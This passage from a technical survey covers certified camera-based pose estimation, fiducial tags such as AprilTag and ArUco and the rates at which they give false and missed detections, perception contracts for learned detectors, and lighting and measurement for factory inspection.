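It then draws an outline around the corner regions, large enough to contain every view of the polygon from that box, and turns on every pixel the outline touches. The resulting enclosing image includes every pixel that any of those views would turn on, and may include some that none of them would.

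When the camera takes a picture, the program compares it with every box. If a pixel is on in the picture but off in the box's enclosing image, no pose in the box could have produced the picture, so the program discards the box. This removes poses from which the sign would look too small or appear in the wrong place. The program also discards a box if the picture has no on pixels in one of the box's corner regions, which removes poses from which the sign would look too large.

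The remaining boxes are coarse, so the program tightens them using the polygon's corners. In the square sign example, if only the distance is unknown and one box covers distances from 0.9 to 1.1 metres, the right-hand corners must lie between columns 417 and 438.5. Suppose the last column of on pixels is column 427, which extends from 426.5 to 427.5. Each corner has to be in an on pixel, so it can't be further right than 427.5, and the sign must be at least 0.992 metres away. Because the polygon is convex, its corners must also be at the boundary of the on area. This places the right-hand corners in column 427, so the sign is at most 1.002 metres away. The range of possible distances shrinks from 20 cm to about 1 cm.

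When all six numbers are unknown, each corner gives a group of linear inequalities, and the program keeps only the part of the box that satisfies all of them. The certified estimate is the union of the remaining parts of the boxes.

### The theorem and its noise budget

By the theorem, the set of poses that the program returns contains the true pose if four conditions hold. The target must consist of known flat polygons, a pinhole camera with known parameters must have taken the image, the true pose must lie somewhere in the space searched, and the boxes must cover that space. The proof is short because every approximation errs toward keeping poses. The enclosing images can be too large but never too small, and the inequalities remove only poses that could not have produced the image. Engineers can also add intervals for the focal length and the target's dimensions, so a sign does not have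 to be perfectly made.

Real images contain wrong pixels, so Ladner and colleagues define a *noise budget*, the largest number of wrong pixels for which a certified estimate remains valid. They also assume that noise never turns off pixels along the target's edges.

The theorem and the discard test, as printed, omit the budget. A single stray pixel in a corner of the image that no view of the target reaches would make the test discard every box, including the one containing the true pose. This seems easy to fix if, with a budget of τ pixels, the program discards a box only when more than τ pixels outside its enclosing image are on. The clean view from the true pose lies entirely inside the enclosing image of the true box, and noise can add at most τ pixels, so the program keeps that box. The experiments presumably made a similar allowance, because the program found poses in noisy images.

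### What the experiments measured

In the first experiment, Ladner and colleagues simulated an aircraft approaching a runway. They sampled 100 random poses and generated 200-by-200-pixel images for three kinds of marking. The second experiment used 138 real images of a slow-moving-vehicle sign, taken by an event camera while a motion-capture system measured the true poses. An event camera reports brightness changes at each pixel instead of taking whole pictures, so edges stand out when something moves. The images were 640 by 480 pixels, and the noise budget was 1% of the pixels, or 3,072.

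| Target | Boxes at the start | Boxes left after discarding | Share of pose space left at the end | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated digits "30" | 5,979 | 42 | 0.16% | 2.8 s |
| Simulated letter R | 3,966 | 29 | 0.30% | 2.1 s |
| Simulated stripes | 1,405 | 31 | 0.64% | 2.1 s |
| Real sign, raw images | 666 | 89 | 5.54% | 3.4 s |
| Real sign, noise reduced | 666 | 49 | 1.17% | 2.1 s |

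The certified estimate contained the true pose in all 138 images. If the images were independent, that result alone could rule out only failure rates above about 2%, at 95% confidence. The proof gives a much stronger guarantee wherever its assumptions hold, so the test is mainly useful for showing that conditions in that laboratory did not visibly violate them.

A set that fills a small share of pose space can still span much of each range, because the space has six dimensions. If a set filled 1.17% of the space and had shrunk equally in every direction, it would still span 48% of each range, or 48 cm out of a metre for the real sign. The actual sets are surely narrower in some directions than others, because a view of a sign usually fixes its distance much better than its tilt. Turning the square sign by 1°, for example, changes the height of each side edge by less than a pixel. A controller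 needs the set's width in the direction of the nearest wall, which the volume doesn't provide.

Depth estimates also become less precise with distance, because the change in depth that corresponds to one pixel grows with the square of the distance. The far end of the simulated approach is seven times as far away as the near end, so one pixel there corresponds to a change in depth 49 times as large. As expected, Ladner and colleagues found that their estimates were tightest close to the runway.

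The mean computing times in these two experiments were 2.1 to 3.4 seconds, long enough for a light aircraft flying at 25 metres per second to cover 50 to 85 metres. The paper's conclusion gives a shorter time, "just over a second". In a further test, the mean rose with image resolution, from 1.5 seconds at 100 by 100 pixels to 4.5 seconds at 500 by 500. The discarding step took less than a quarter of a second in the simulation, so a machine could act on the coarse set first. Tightening took nearly all the remaining time and shrank the sets by a factor of roughly 7 to 14. The program ran in MATLAB on an ordinary processor. A graphics processor would probably make it a good deal faster, because the program can treat the boxes in parallel. Preparing the boxes took between ten minutes and two hours for each simulated marking, but this only has to be done once.

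### Training a network on generated images

This line of work began with a different question, how to check a neural network that lands an aircraft. Verification tools could already prove that every input in one range leads to an output in another. But the inputs to a network that reads images are pixels, and nobody could describe the images a landing aircraft might see as a range of pixel values. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, got round this by writing the camera as a neural network, with weights calculated from the geometry of the camera and runway. They joined it to the network that controlled the aircraft, so that the combined network took the aircraft's position and angle as input and produced a control command. Existing tools could check this combined network.

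The first version modeled only a two-line runway in 16-by-16-pixel images, without noise. Checking one region of the state space took 76 seconds on average. At that rate, checking all 4,096 regions would take about three and a half days.

Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, use the same idea to design a pose estimator. Their *geometric generative model* has the layers of a neural network, but none of it is learned. It takes a pose and draws the image that the target would produce. To decide whether a pixel is inside a polygon, the model calculates a number for each edge, with a sign that depends on which side of the edge the pixel is on. The pixel is inside if all the signs agree. The model checks this by comparing the sum of the numbers' absolute values with the absolute value of their sum. For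 2, 3 and 4, both are 9, so the pixel is inside. For −2, 3 and 4, they are 9 and 5, so it is outside.

The model can produce any number of images whose exact pose is known, and Santa Cruz and colleagues used them to train an ordinary neural network to estimate poses. They then tested the network on a grid that covered the whole permitted range, with steps of 50 mm and 5°. This came to 1.58 million poses for the slow-vehicle sign and 5.83 million for a model of runway markings measuring 30 by 10 cm. To cover the poses between the grid points as well, they derive the bound

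error ≤ (δ + η)(L₁L₂ + 1) + ε

Here ε is the largest error on the grid and η is the grid step. L₁ limits how much the image can change for a given change in pose, and L₂ limits how much the network's output can change for a given change in the image. The term δ accounts for different poses that produce the same image. Any pose is close to some grid pose, so the two images should be similar, and so should the network's outputs. The error therefore can't be much larger than ε.

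For the sign, with δ = 0, L₁ = 1 and L₂ = 0.1651, the bound is 50 × 1.1651 + 375.4 = 433.7 mm, and the bound on rotation is 21.8°. For the runway model, the bounds are 2,033 mm and 31.5°. Median errors were much smaller, at 57 mm for the sign and 128 mm for the runway model. But the camera was never more than four metres in front of the runway model, and at that range a guarantee of about two metres would be little use to a vehicle.

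The proof also has a gap. An image whose pixels are either on or off changes in jumps. When a pixel is about to switch, an arbitrarily small camera movement can switch it, so no finite value of L₁ can hold. Santa Cruz and colleagues set L₁ to 1 without deriving it. A companion proof about detecting the target shows how serious this is. In that proof, L₁ is taken to imply that any two poses less than a certain distance apart produce identical images, which would mean a camera could travel anywhere in steps shorter than that distance without its image ever changing.

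The bound is therefore better treated as a very large test with a margin added. The test is evidence about the grid poses, but the further accuracy checks on generated images also drew their poses from the grid, so they don't show what happens between its points. Ladner and colleagues avoid this gap because each enclosing image covers every pose in its box, jumps included. Feeding such enclosures through the network with a verification tool might repair the network's guarantee.

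Santa Cruz and colleagues compared the network with five standard geometric solvers, which match corners in the image to corners of the target and calculate the pose directly. On the sign, the best solver had a median position error of 3.7 mm, about a fifteenth of the network's. But four of the solvers returned a pose in the permitted range for only 70% to 86% of the images, and the fifth rarely returned one. The worst rotation errors of those four were between 66° and 82°. The network always returned an answer, and its worst rotation error was 11.5°. The better choice depends on whether the machine can tolerate a coarse estimate better than an occasional very large error.

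### Views that look alike

Most of the solvers' very large errors on the sign probably come from its symmetry. The sign is an equilateral triangle with the corners cut off, so turning it by 120° in its own plane leaves the image unchanged. No program can distinguish those poses using the image alone.

Santa Cruz and colleagues call a target *δ-identifiable* if any two poses that produce the same image are at most δ apart. Since an image has a finite number of pixels and a pose can vary continuously, δ can never be exactly zero. They estimated it by generating an image for every grid pose and looking for duplicates. They found none, so they used zero in the bound, but the grid is too coarse to reveal nearby poses that produce the same image. In the square sign example, every distance from 0.992 to 1.002 metres gives the same image. An ambiguity of a centimetre is small compared with an error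 of 375 mm, though it would matter for a more accurate estimator.

For symmetric targets, δ would be enormous, so Santa Cruz and colleagues restrict the permitted rotations until only one of the matching poses remains. The guarantee then holds only if the vehicle never leans beyond those limits, which is a reasonable assumption for a car but less so for a drone. Ladner and colleagues' method could instead return a set in several separate pieces, one for each matching pose. Tag designers avoid the problem by choosing codes that look different when rotated.

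Runway markings also have a symmetric outline, and only the digits and stripes inside it show the marking's orientation. These details merge when seen from far away. When Santa Cruz and colleagues segmented the images for one of the solvers' matching methods, they typically found 12 separate parts instead of the marking's actual 19.

To deal with other objects in the picture, Santa Cruz and colleagues compute a mask for each region of poses that contains every pixel the target could occupy, and erase everything outside it. They tested this on 1,320 recorded frames of the runway model among other objects, varying only two directions of position and one angle, with the poses divided into 27 regions. In the frames they show, the masks removed most of the clutter and left the markings intact. The network then processed all 27 masked images in about 4 milliseconds on a desktop graphics processor.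 Ladner and colleagues' program takes several hundred times as long for one image.

Any clutter left inside the mask has to fit within the noise budget. If some is left, the program may return several candidate poses, with a guarantee only that one of them is close to the true pose. Santa Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that a larger budget also makes false detections easier. Any object whose image differs from a view of the target by fewer pixels than the budget can be mistaken for the target.

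### What the assumptions require of the scene

Both methods require the target to be fully visible, its edges to be clear and the number of wrong pixels to stay within the limit. These are claims about the world, like Horswill's claim that the carpet has no texture.

The assumption about edges is the easiest to underestimate. If frost hides the outer 6 mm of the 40 cm square sign on every side, the sign viewed from one metre looks exactly like an intact sign at 1.03 metres. The frost has turned off only about 2,700 pixels, within the budget of 3,072, but they are all along the edge. A program that relies on the edges will calculate that the sign is at least 1.03 metres away, so its certified estimate will exclude the true distance. An error of 3 cm may not matter, but the certificate is false, and this can't be detected from the image. Worn road paint could have the same effect.

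The method also assumes that the target has the expected dimensions. A half-size copy of a stop sign at half the distance produces an identical image, so the system could estimate that a car is twice as far from the sign as it is. Ladner and colleagues list bad weather and deliberate tampering with the target among the limitations of their work.

They set the noise budget from the camera's recordings. That is a sensible way to choose a number, but success on the same recordings can't show that the budget will hold in rain or under a low sun. A budget for a road vehicle would need its own statistical evidence, collected across seasons and places.

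Some processing also happens before the proof begins. Santa Cruz and colleagues collected events in windows of 100 milliseconds, averaged ten of the resulting frames, chose a brightness threshold automatically and deleted small isolated patches. If this cleaning deletes part of a sign, it breaks the assumption about edges just as frost would. But cleaning is hard to omit, because it reduced the certified sets in Ladner and colleagues' real images from 5.54% of the pose space to 1.17%.

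A machine can detect some false assumptions by itself. If comparison with the image rules out every box, at least one assumption must be false, and the machine can stop or switch to another sensor. However, a remaining box does not prove that the assumptions are true, because the frosted sign and the toy sign would both leave boxes that fit the image perfectly.

### Contracts for learned perception

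A rival approach is to keep the learned detector and work out how wrong it can be before the whole system becomes unsafe. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) expresses this limit as a *perception contract*, a logical formula that defines which pairs of true and estimated values are acceptable. A pair is acceptable if the controller, acting on the estimate, still preserves a condition that guarantees safety. For example, a car in the middle of its lane can tolerate a larger error than one at the edge pointing outwards.

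Proof tools can check that a modelled vehicle stays safe with any detector that meets the contract. Testing is still needed to judge whether a particular detector meets it, because the images still have no specification. Astorga and colleagues derived contracts for a simulated lane-following car and a simulated farm robot driving between crop rows. On images from new simulated drives, the car's contracts correctly separated acceptable from unacceptable estimates about 99.9% of the time in regions where the training images had caused no unsafe action, and 80% to 89% of the time in the other regions.

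In the earlier paper *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues measured how often a network's output stayed within simple limits that kept the system safe. With 300 test images for a region, they could be 90% confident that the true rate was at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured one. This bound holds only for the mix of roads and lighting they sampled.

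These case studies also use regular scenes. The lanes are straight with parallel edges, and the crop rows are 76 cm apart, so the controller needs only a heading and a distance from the centre line from the camera. A contract for a busy junction would need to cover far more quantities, including the positions of people.

A contract can also serve as a runtime monitor, a program that checks the detector's output while the machine operates. The check takes about 3 milliseconds, but it needs the true position for comparison, so it suits a test track with extra sensors better than an ordinary road. *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2023) describes a check that does not need the true position. The program uses the runway's known geometry to compute a certified set of positions from the image. It accepts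 the network's estimate if the estimate lies inside the set, and otherwise substitutes the centre of the set. The check is valid only if no other object in view looks like a runway and nothing overlaps the part of the image where the runway could be.

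## Laboratory and benchmark tests of tags

AprilTag's calculated false detection rate assumes that squares in the background contain random bits, and the certified pose estimates assume that a target's edges are clear. Both assumptions can be checked only with real images.

### False tags in ordinary photographs

Wang and Olson ran the old and new AprilTag detectors on 421,049 photographs from LabelMe, a public collection of indoor and outdoor scenes. None of the photographs contained a tag, so every detection was false. Both detectors looked for the 587 codes of the 36h11 family and corrected up to two wrong bits, a setting chosen to make false detections more likely.

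The old detector found 51.1 million candidate squares and accepted 145 of them. The new one found 13.6 million and accepted 6. For random bits and four orientations, the calculation would predict about 1,160 acceptances for the old detector and 310 for the new one.

Part of the gap comes from the designers' choice of complex codes, which natural patterns rarely match. This applies to both detectors, so it can't explain the difference between them. The new detector found about a quarter as many candidates as the old one but made only a twenty-fourth as many false detections. Wang and Olson found that noisy patches of an image were the most likely to pass as tags, which makes sense because noise resembles the random bits of the calculation more closely than anything else in a photograph does. The new detector fits fewer squares to noise than the old one.

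Six false detections in 421,049 images is one per 70,000. At 30 images a second, that would be one every 39 minutes, whereas the calculation gave one every 45 seconds. Six is a small count, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 18 to 105 minutes.

These times hold only if every image shows a new scene, but successive frames from a robot mostly show the same one. If the view changed every ten seconds, and each view produced a false tag in all its frames or in none, the robot would go about eight days between false tags, but each would last ten seconds. The share of frames with a false tag would be the same as if every frame showed a new scene.

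In *LFTag* (2020), Ben Wang repeated the test with AprilTag 3 on 266,995 LabelMe images and varied how many wrong bits the detector would correct. As with 36h11, each family's name gives its number of bits and then its smallest Hamming distance.

| Family | Codes | False detections, no wrong bits allowed | Up to one | Up to two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16h5 | 30 | 2,262 | 44,577 | 412,243 |
| 25h9 | 35 | 3 | 119 | 1,430 |
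| 36h11 | 587 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| 41h12 | 2,115 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The zero false detections for 36h11 show only that the rate is below one in 89,000 images at 95% confidence, or one per 49 minutes. A stronger figure requires combining the measurements with a count of accepted patterns. Refusing all wrong bits divides that count by 667, which would stretch Wang and Olson's 39 minutes to 18 days. Results for the smaller families suggest that this is not too optimistic. For 16h5, the same change divided the accepted patterns by 137 and the false detections by 182. False detections probably fell by more because the codes themselves are complex, while some patterns two bits away from them are simpler and therefore more common in real scenes.

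Ignoring unexpected tags reduces false detections about as much as turning off bit correction. A robot that needs only one of the 587 tags would falsely detect it once every 16 days on average, even with two-bit correction. Without bit correction, the average interval would be about 29 years, too long for any practical test to confirm.

With two-bit correction, a detector using the 16h5 family accepts a quarter of all squares with random bit patterns, and it produced an average of 1.5 false tags per photograph. People still use the family because its tags have fewer, larger cells, which a camera can read from farther away.

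### Missed tags

To measure that advantage, Ben Wang simulated a 640 by 480 pixel camera, with a focal length of 320 pixels, viewing tags one metre wide. At full resolution, the detector first missed a 16h5 tag at 30.1 metres and a 36h11 tag at 23.4 metres. By default, the detector halves the image's resolution to save time, and with that setting both families failed at just under 20 metres. The full-resolution limit for 36h11 corresponds to a tag about 14 pixels wide in the image, so the same camera would miss a 17 cm tag at about four metres. Viewing angle mattered less, as the detector at full resolution read every tag until the camera was about 77° from head-on.

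Those images were clean renderings. For *BlobBoards*, a paper about a rival marker, Pritts, Sauer and colleagues (2026) photographed real flat panels, each carrying 30 printed markers between 4 and 12 cm wide. They placed the camera one, two and three metres away and turned the panel in steps of 10° from edge-on to edge-on, while a motion-capture system measured its true pose. AprilTag found 74% of the visible tags, and ArUco, a similar square tag with a widely used free detector, found 58%. For the smallest tags, the rates were 69% and 45%. These averages depend on how many steep views the test includes, so they are better for comparing systems than for predicting how often a particular robot will miss a tag.

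Movement during the exposure blurs a tag's cells together. In *Recursive ArUco Markers*, Muñoz-Salinas, Romero-Ramirez and Garrido-Jurado (2026) added blur to images of tags. The standard ArUco detector read all of them until the blur reached 10% of the tag's width. For a 30 cm tag and an exposure of a hundredth of a second, that limit corresponds to a sideways speed of three metres per second.

Covering a small part of the tag harms detection much more. Pritts and colleagues masked one corner of each marker in their photographs. AprilTag's detection rate fell from 74% to 11% and ArUco's from 58% to 23% when a tenth of the area was covered. AprilTag detected no markers when a fifth was covered. The mask always crossed the tag's border, which the detector needs to find the square, so a stain of the same size in the middle might do less harm.

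### Two orientations from one square

A larger Hamming distance does nothing for errors in pose, and a flat tag is prone to one large error in particular. When the camera sees the tag nearly head-on, two different orientations produce almost the same image. Suppose a tag of width w is at distance Z from a camera with focal length f, and it turns by an angle θ about its vertical axis. Its near edge then looks taller than its far edge by about

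f w² sin θ / Z²

The tag also looks narrower by a factor of cos θ, but that factor is the same for left and right turns, so only the edge heights show the direction. With a focal length of 533 pixels, a 10 cm tag two metres away is 27 pixels wide, and turning it by 10° makes one edge 0.23 pixels taller than the other. A measurement error slightly larger than that reverses the comparison, and the program may then report a turn of 10° in the wrong direction, an error of 20°. According to *Curvature as a Baseline* (2026), a paper about curved markers, a program can also mistake the narrowing for an increase in distance.

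Modern solvers calculate both orientations and measure how well each fits the four corners. *Mapping and Localization from Planar Markers* (2016) explains that the better fit is always right if the corners are exact but may not be if they are noisy, so neither choice is safe when the fits are similar. In *Resolving Marker Pose Ambiguity by Robust Rotation Averaging with Clique Constraints* (2019), Ch'ng, Sogi and colleagues class about a quarter of solutions as ambiguous and advise against taking the midpoint of the two orientations, because they can be very different.

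In the motion-capture test, AprilTag's median rotation error was only 0.5°, but 124 of its estimates, roughly one in ten, were wrong by more than 10°. Pritts and colleagues attribute these large errors to the ambiguity. Three occurred at one metre, 27 at two metres and 94 at three. The formula predicts this kind of increase, because the difference in edge height shrinks with the square of the distance.

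Wakiuchi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026), in *quARtet Marker*, point out that a tag is easiest to detect from directly in front, where its measured orientation is least reliable. In their test, a robot arm held a 35 mm tag about 22 cm from a fixed camera. The mean orientation error was 2.18° when the tag faced the camera, and at most 0.6° in the slanted views. They then replaced the tag with four smaller ones on a 3D-printed block of the same width, each tilted by 18°, so that the camera always saw some of them at an angle. The head-on error fell to between 0.24° and 0.47°, depending on the layout. These errors are relative to the movements commanded from the arm, not to an independent measurement. The tilted tags also made an object harder to grip, because a robot's gripper needs flat surfaces to hold. An object with the most accurate layout on its sides slipped about a hundred times as far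 in the gripper as one with flat tags.

An error in a tag's estimated orientation can become an error in a drone's estimated position. A drone that is ten metres from its landing pad, in a direction 10° from vertical, is 1.7 metres to one side. If its program picks the wrong orientation for the tag, it will place the drone 1.7 metres to the other side, and the steering target will jump by about 3.5 metres. Many designs avoid this by fixing the camera to point straight down and ignoring the tag's orientation, but a gust of wind can then tilt the drone so that the camera loses sight of the pad.

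In *Evaluation of April Tag and WhyCode Fiducial Systems*, Springer and Kyas (2022) measured how often such jumps would affect a drone with a movable camera. They recorded 33 videos of 30 cm tags while moving a camera slowly, so any fast movement in the estimates had to be an error. They counted a jump when the tag seemed to rotate faster than one radian (57°) per second and, in the same frame, a position coordinate changed sign while keeping at least 80% of its size. The AprilTag family 48h12 jumped significantly less often than 24h10, which Springer and Kyas had designed with fewer cells in the hope of faster detection. They also modified the detector for WhyCode, a round tag with a ring of printed teeth, to check both possible orientations against the edges of the teeth, which significantly reduced the jumps without noticeably slowing detection. No drone flew in these tests, so they don't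 show how a flight controller would respond to a jump.

A certified estimate would include both orientations, so the controller would know that it had two possible positions to allow for.

### Landing pads and spacecraft

A landing pad tag large enough to see from high up no longer fits in the picture just before touchdown. Muñoz-Salinas and colleagues solve this by printing a small copy of the tag inside each of its cells, and smaller copies inside those. Copies in black cells have their colours reversed. To read a cell, the detector samples only the margin around the copy.

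A simulation compared an ordinary tag with a nested one, which has smaller copies inside its cells, on pads one metre wide at distances from half a metre to 100 metres and angles up to 80°. The nested tag worked at very short range, where the ordinary tag failed, and remained readable up to about 63 metres. However, it was readable from only 48% of the simulated viewpoints, compared with 79% for the ordinary tag, because nesting leaves less of each cell to show its own colour. Its main advantage came when part of the pad was out of view. The detector still found a copy every time with 65% of the pad's image area outside the frame, while the ordinary tag failed with 25% outside.

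They also flew a small drone once, up to 15 metres above a 30 cm pad and back down. Detection was intermittent above 14 metres and failed at the very start and end of the flight, but was otherwise continuous. On the ground, the camera was too close to see any copy. Just before landing, the drone automatically turned its camera forwards to protect it, so it touched down without the pad in view.

All the copies carry the same identity number, which lets a drone recognise its own pad at any height. But the program can't determine the size of the copy in view from that number, so it needs other evidence, such as the surrounding cells or an altimeter reading, to calculate the drone's height.

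The choice of code is a bigger concern. The simulated pad used the 16h5 family, and Muñoz-Salinas and colleagues recommend small grids for their range but report no test on images without tags. In Ben Wang's test, this family produced 2,262 false detections even when the detector allowed no wrong bits. A drone looking for just one of the 30 codes would have made about 75 false detections, or one per 3,500 photographs. Wang used a different detector, but the nested one also accepts tags with black and white swapped, which makes background squares more likely to match. A designer who has room for a larger pad would do better to use a longer code and enlarge the pad to get the extra range.

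Spacecraft that refuel or repair one another have the same problem of range, in harsher light. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics released a draft standard for spacecraft markers, S-155, for public comment in February 2025. According to *Spacecraft Fiducial Marker for Autonomous Rendezvous, Proximity Operations, and Docking* (Thakur, Vrba and Saska, 2026), the draft requires markers to have crisp edges, a unique identity and enough detail for a full pose. Markers are hard to add once a satellite is in orbit, so its builder has to fit them before launch, for a servicing craft that may not exist yet.

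Thakur and colleagues designed AstraTag, a marker divided into triangles that repeats its code on a smaller scale at the centre. They compared it with AprilTag and an older nested version of ArUco on model spacecraft, lit by a single lamp against a dark background. On a flat surface, all three markers worked almost perfectly across the distances tested. On a cylinder, the nested ArUco's average detection rate fell from 99% to 22%, because the curve bent the straight edges that its detector relies on. AstraTag's program can correct for the bend, and it still found at least 97% of the markers when the cylinder had turned by 70°. AprilTag found 56% at that angle, and all three failed at 80°.

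AprilTag found every marker at every distance on the cylinder, but its print covered 2.76 times the area of the others because its specified size excludes an outer ring of cells. Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison would need equal areas. They also tested an AstraTag on anodised aluminium, a material that can survive in orbit. At 30 cm, glare from the metal prevented detection when the program allowed three wrong bits out of 48, but not when it allowed five. Allowing five makes each code match about 100 times as many patterns. Even so, a random square would match a given code in a given orientation only once in 146 million tries, so a long code can allow this many errors.

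### Learned detectors and the printed code

Hand-defined tag detectors work poorly when a tag's border is covered or the image is blurred, and learned detectors may do better. BlobBoards, a partly learned system, uses a printed pattern of hundreds of soft-edged dots at random positions. A hand-written program finds the dots, and a neural network describes the surroundings of each dot as a list of 128 numbers. The program matches these lists with stored ones, then checks that the positions of the matched dots fit a single flat board.

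The system found 80% of the boards in the motion-capture test, and 69% when half of each board was covered. On the smallest boards, its median position error was 3.6 mm, compared with about 33 mm for AprilTag. The improvement is partly due to the boards themselves, because even the smallest have about 200 dots to measure, compared with four corners on a square tag. The system took two seconds per image on a graphics processor, while AprilTag took a ninth of a second on a CPU.

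Pritts and colleagues found no wrong identities among 1,346 detections. If the detections were independent, that would rule out only error rates above about one in 450. The program also had only 30 boards to choose from, all of them in view. Nobody can count the patterns that would pass as a BlobBoard, as anyone can for AprilTag, because the network's rule for similarity isn't written down. Pritts and colleagues report that a tree can produce enough dot-like features to pass the geometric check by chance, so they rely on the network's comparison to reject such matches.

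A system can also keep the printed code and use learning for only part of the processing. In *A Semantic Communication Approach to Fiducial Marker Processing in 5G-Enabled Edge SLAM*, by Radovanovic, Ninkovic and colleagues (2026), the AprilTag 2 detector finds each tag and reads its code, and a neural network then locates 16 points on the tag for calculating the pose. Because the detector still reads the code, the specification for identity and the calculated rate of false detections still apply. The neural network can't recover a tag that the detector has missed, and its errors in placing the points have no proven limit.

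The opposite arrangement would address missed detections. A network would propose where a tag might be, and a written rule would read the cells and accept only valid codes. An engineer could still state exactly what the rule accepts, whatever the network proposed. But the calculated rate of false detections would hold only if the rule read the cells from the image itself and the number of proposals were limited. A network that supplied the bits could supply a valid code for a blank wall, and one that tried a thousand slightly different outlines for each object would give that object up to a thousand chances to match. Neither condition limits the rate of missed tags, which is no better specified for a learned detector than for a hand-defined one.

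### Moving to a new site

Some of these results should hold anywhere because they depend mainly on geometry. An engineer who knows the lens, the size of the tag and the speed of the machine can calculate whether the tag will be at least 14 pixels wide, less than 77° from head-on and blurred by less than a tenth of its width. The engineer can also use these details to calculate how small a difference in edge height the program must measure to tell left from right.

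Backgrounds and lighting differ from site to site. LabelMe's photographs may resemble a street or an office well enough, but a warehouse can have thousands of printed labels in view. It may also contain another company's AprilTags, which match perfectly, and a test on photographs without tags can't reveal that problem.

Before installing tags at a new site, an engineer can run the detector there and count candidate squares and false detections. The candidate count gives an early warning. If the site has 300 per image, compared with 32 in LabelMe, false detections will probably be about ten times as frequent. Showing directly that false detections are rare takes much longer. Supporting a rate below one in a million scenes at 95% confidence requires three million separate scenes without an error, which is almost a year of driving at one new scene every ten seconds. The test would cover only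 that year's lamps, labels and weather, so it could miss glare from a light installed later above a charging station.

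## Factory inspection under controlled lighting

On a production line, the same company usually controls the product, the camera and the lamp, so its engineers can adjust the light until a defect produces a simple pattern of bright and dark pixels. A robot that reads tags, by contrast, has to work under whatever lighting its building has. Like "pedestrian", "defective" has no inherent meaning in pixels, but with the right lamp, engineers can translate "this shaft is too thick" into "the dark band is more than 1,202 pixels wide", which a program can check.

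### Lamps, lenses and clamps

A backlight is a bright panel behind a part that makes it appear to the camera as a silhouette, without colour or texture. Assembly's *Guided by Vision* describes a packing line with a lamp under a translucent conveyor belt and a camera four feet above it. The camera records where each part lies and which way it points, and a robot picks the part up. However, a backlight does not reveal details on the face of the part.

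To find scratches, engineers use dark-field lighting, which places the lamp almost level with the surface. Smooth metal reflects this light past the camera and looks dark, but the sides of a scratch reflect some of it into the lens, so the scratch shows as a bright line. A scratch that runs in the same direction as the light may stay dark, so many rigs use a ring of lamps.

Shiny parts can also reflect a lamp as a bright spot, which a program may mistake for a defect. A white dome around the part prevents this by spreading light evenly from all sides. But it also lights the sides of a shallow scratch as brightly as the surrounding metal, so the scratch is harder to see. What the program counts as a defect therefore depends on the lighting as well as the code.

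Movement can also separate a defect from its surroundings. One machine in *Comparing visual inspection methods for parenteral products in hospital pharmacy* spins a vial of injectable liquid, then takes 40 pictures in succession. Marks on the glass stay still while loose particles drift, so the program looks for anything that moves. The machine's detection limit was 0.1 mm for most particles but 1 mm for fibres.

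Measurements also depend on the part's distance from the camera. Through an ordinary lens, a part 200 mm away looks 0.5% wider if it moves 1 mm closer, an error of 0.06 mm for a 12 mm shaft. A telecentric lens accepts only light that travels parallel to its axis, so the part's apparent size stays constant over a range of distances. The front of the lens has to be at least as wide as the area it measures, so telecentric lenses for large parts are expensive.

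Clamps and triggers fix the part's position in the image. If a shaft is tilted by 2°, a measurement straight across the image comes out 0.007 mm too wide. On a belt moving at half a metre per second, a 1-millisecond exposure smears the edge over 0.5 mm. A sensor therefore detects the part's arrival and fires a flash of perhaps 20 microseconds, which reduces the smear to 0.01 mm.

### CONSIGHT's line of light

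In a technique known as structured light, light projected at a slant can show an object's height as a sideways shift in the light. General Motors used it in CONSIGHT, which its engineers developed in the late 1970s to guide robots picking parts off a moving belt. Holland, Rossol and colleagues (1980), in *A Vision–Controlled Robot for Part Transfer*, describe a robot that could pick up randomly placed parts in a visually cluttered factory. Brightness alone is unreliable for finding parts there, because a dirty casting can look much like a dirty belt.

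A lamp projected a narrow line of light across the belt at a slant, and a camera directly above looked only at the strip where the line landed. When a casting moved into the beam, the light struck the top of the casting before it could reach the belt. Seen from above, the line had shifted along the belt by

shift = h tan α

where h is the height of the casting and α is the angle between the beam and the vertical. At 45°, a casting 30 mm high would shift the line by 30 mm, well outside the camera's strip. The camera therefore saw light where the belt was bare and darkness where there was a part, whatever colour the part was.

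CONSIGHT's two lamps lit the same strip of the belt from opposite sides, so the strip stayed lit until a casting arrived. With a single lamp, a tall casting would block the slanting beam before reaching the strip, and the program would record the part as longer than it was. The program stacked successive strips into a silhouette, using the belt's measured movement to space them correctly. It then calculated the part's position and orientation from the silhouette.

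In effect, CONSIGHT defined a part as anything tall enough to shift the line of light out of the camera's view. A thin washer might not qualify, and two touching castings would count as one part. This definition worked for General Motors because the company also controlled what went onto the belt. *Vision system sorts castings at General Motors Canada* (Baumann and Wilmshurst, 1982) reports that the first production system sorted up to six kinds of casting at an Ontario foundry, using three robots to handle up to 1,400 castings an hour. That throughput shows the method could keep up in a harsh environment, but not how often it made mistakes.

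### Measuring a backlit shaft

Suppose a drawing calls for a steel shaft 12 mm in diameter, with a tolerance of 20 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre) either way. The shaft rests in a V-shaped block in front of a bright panel, and a telecentric lens forms its image. To find the scale, an engineer puts a reference pin of known diameter in the same block. If a 12.000 mm pin spans 1,200.0 pixels, each pixel covers 10 µm. An acceptable shaft is then 1,198 to 1,202 pixels wide, so the program has to locate each edge to within a fraction of a pixel.

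The panel has a brightness of 200 and the shaft 20, so the program sets its threshold halfway between them, at 110. The edges are slightly blurred, which lets the program locate them to a fraction of a pixel. Along one row of the image, pixel 412 has a brightness of 150 and pixel 413 has 60. If the brightness falls evenly between their centres, it reaches 110 at (150 − 110) / (150 − 60) = 0.44 of the way, which puts the left edge at 412.44. On the right, the brightness rises from 40 at pixel 1612 to 140 at pixel 1613, which puts that edge at 1612.70. The shaft is therefore 1,200.26 pixels wide, or 12.003 mm, and it passes. A real program would usually repeat this over many rows and average the results.

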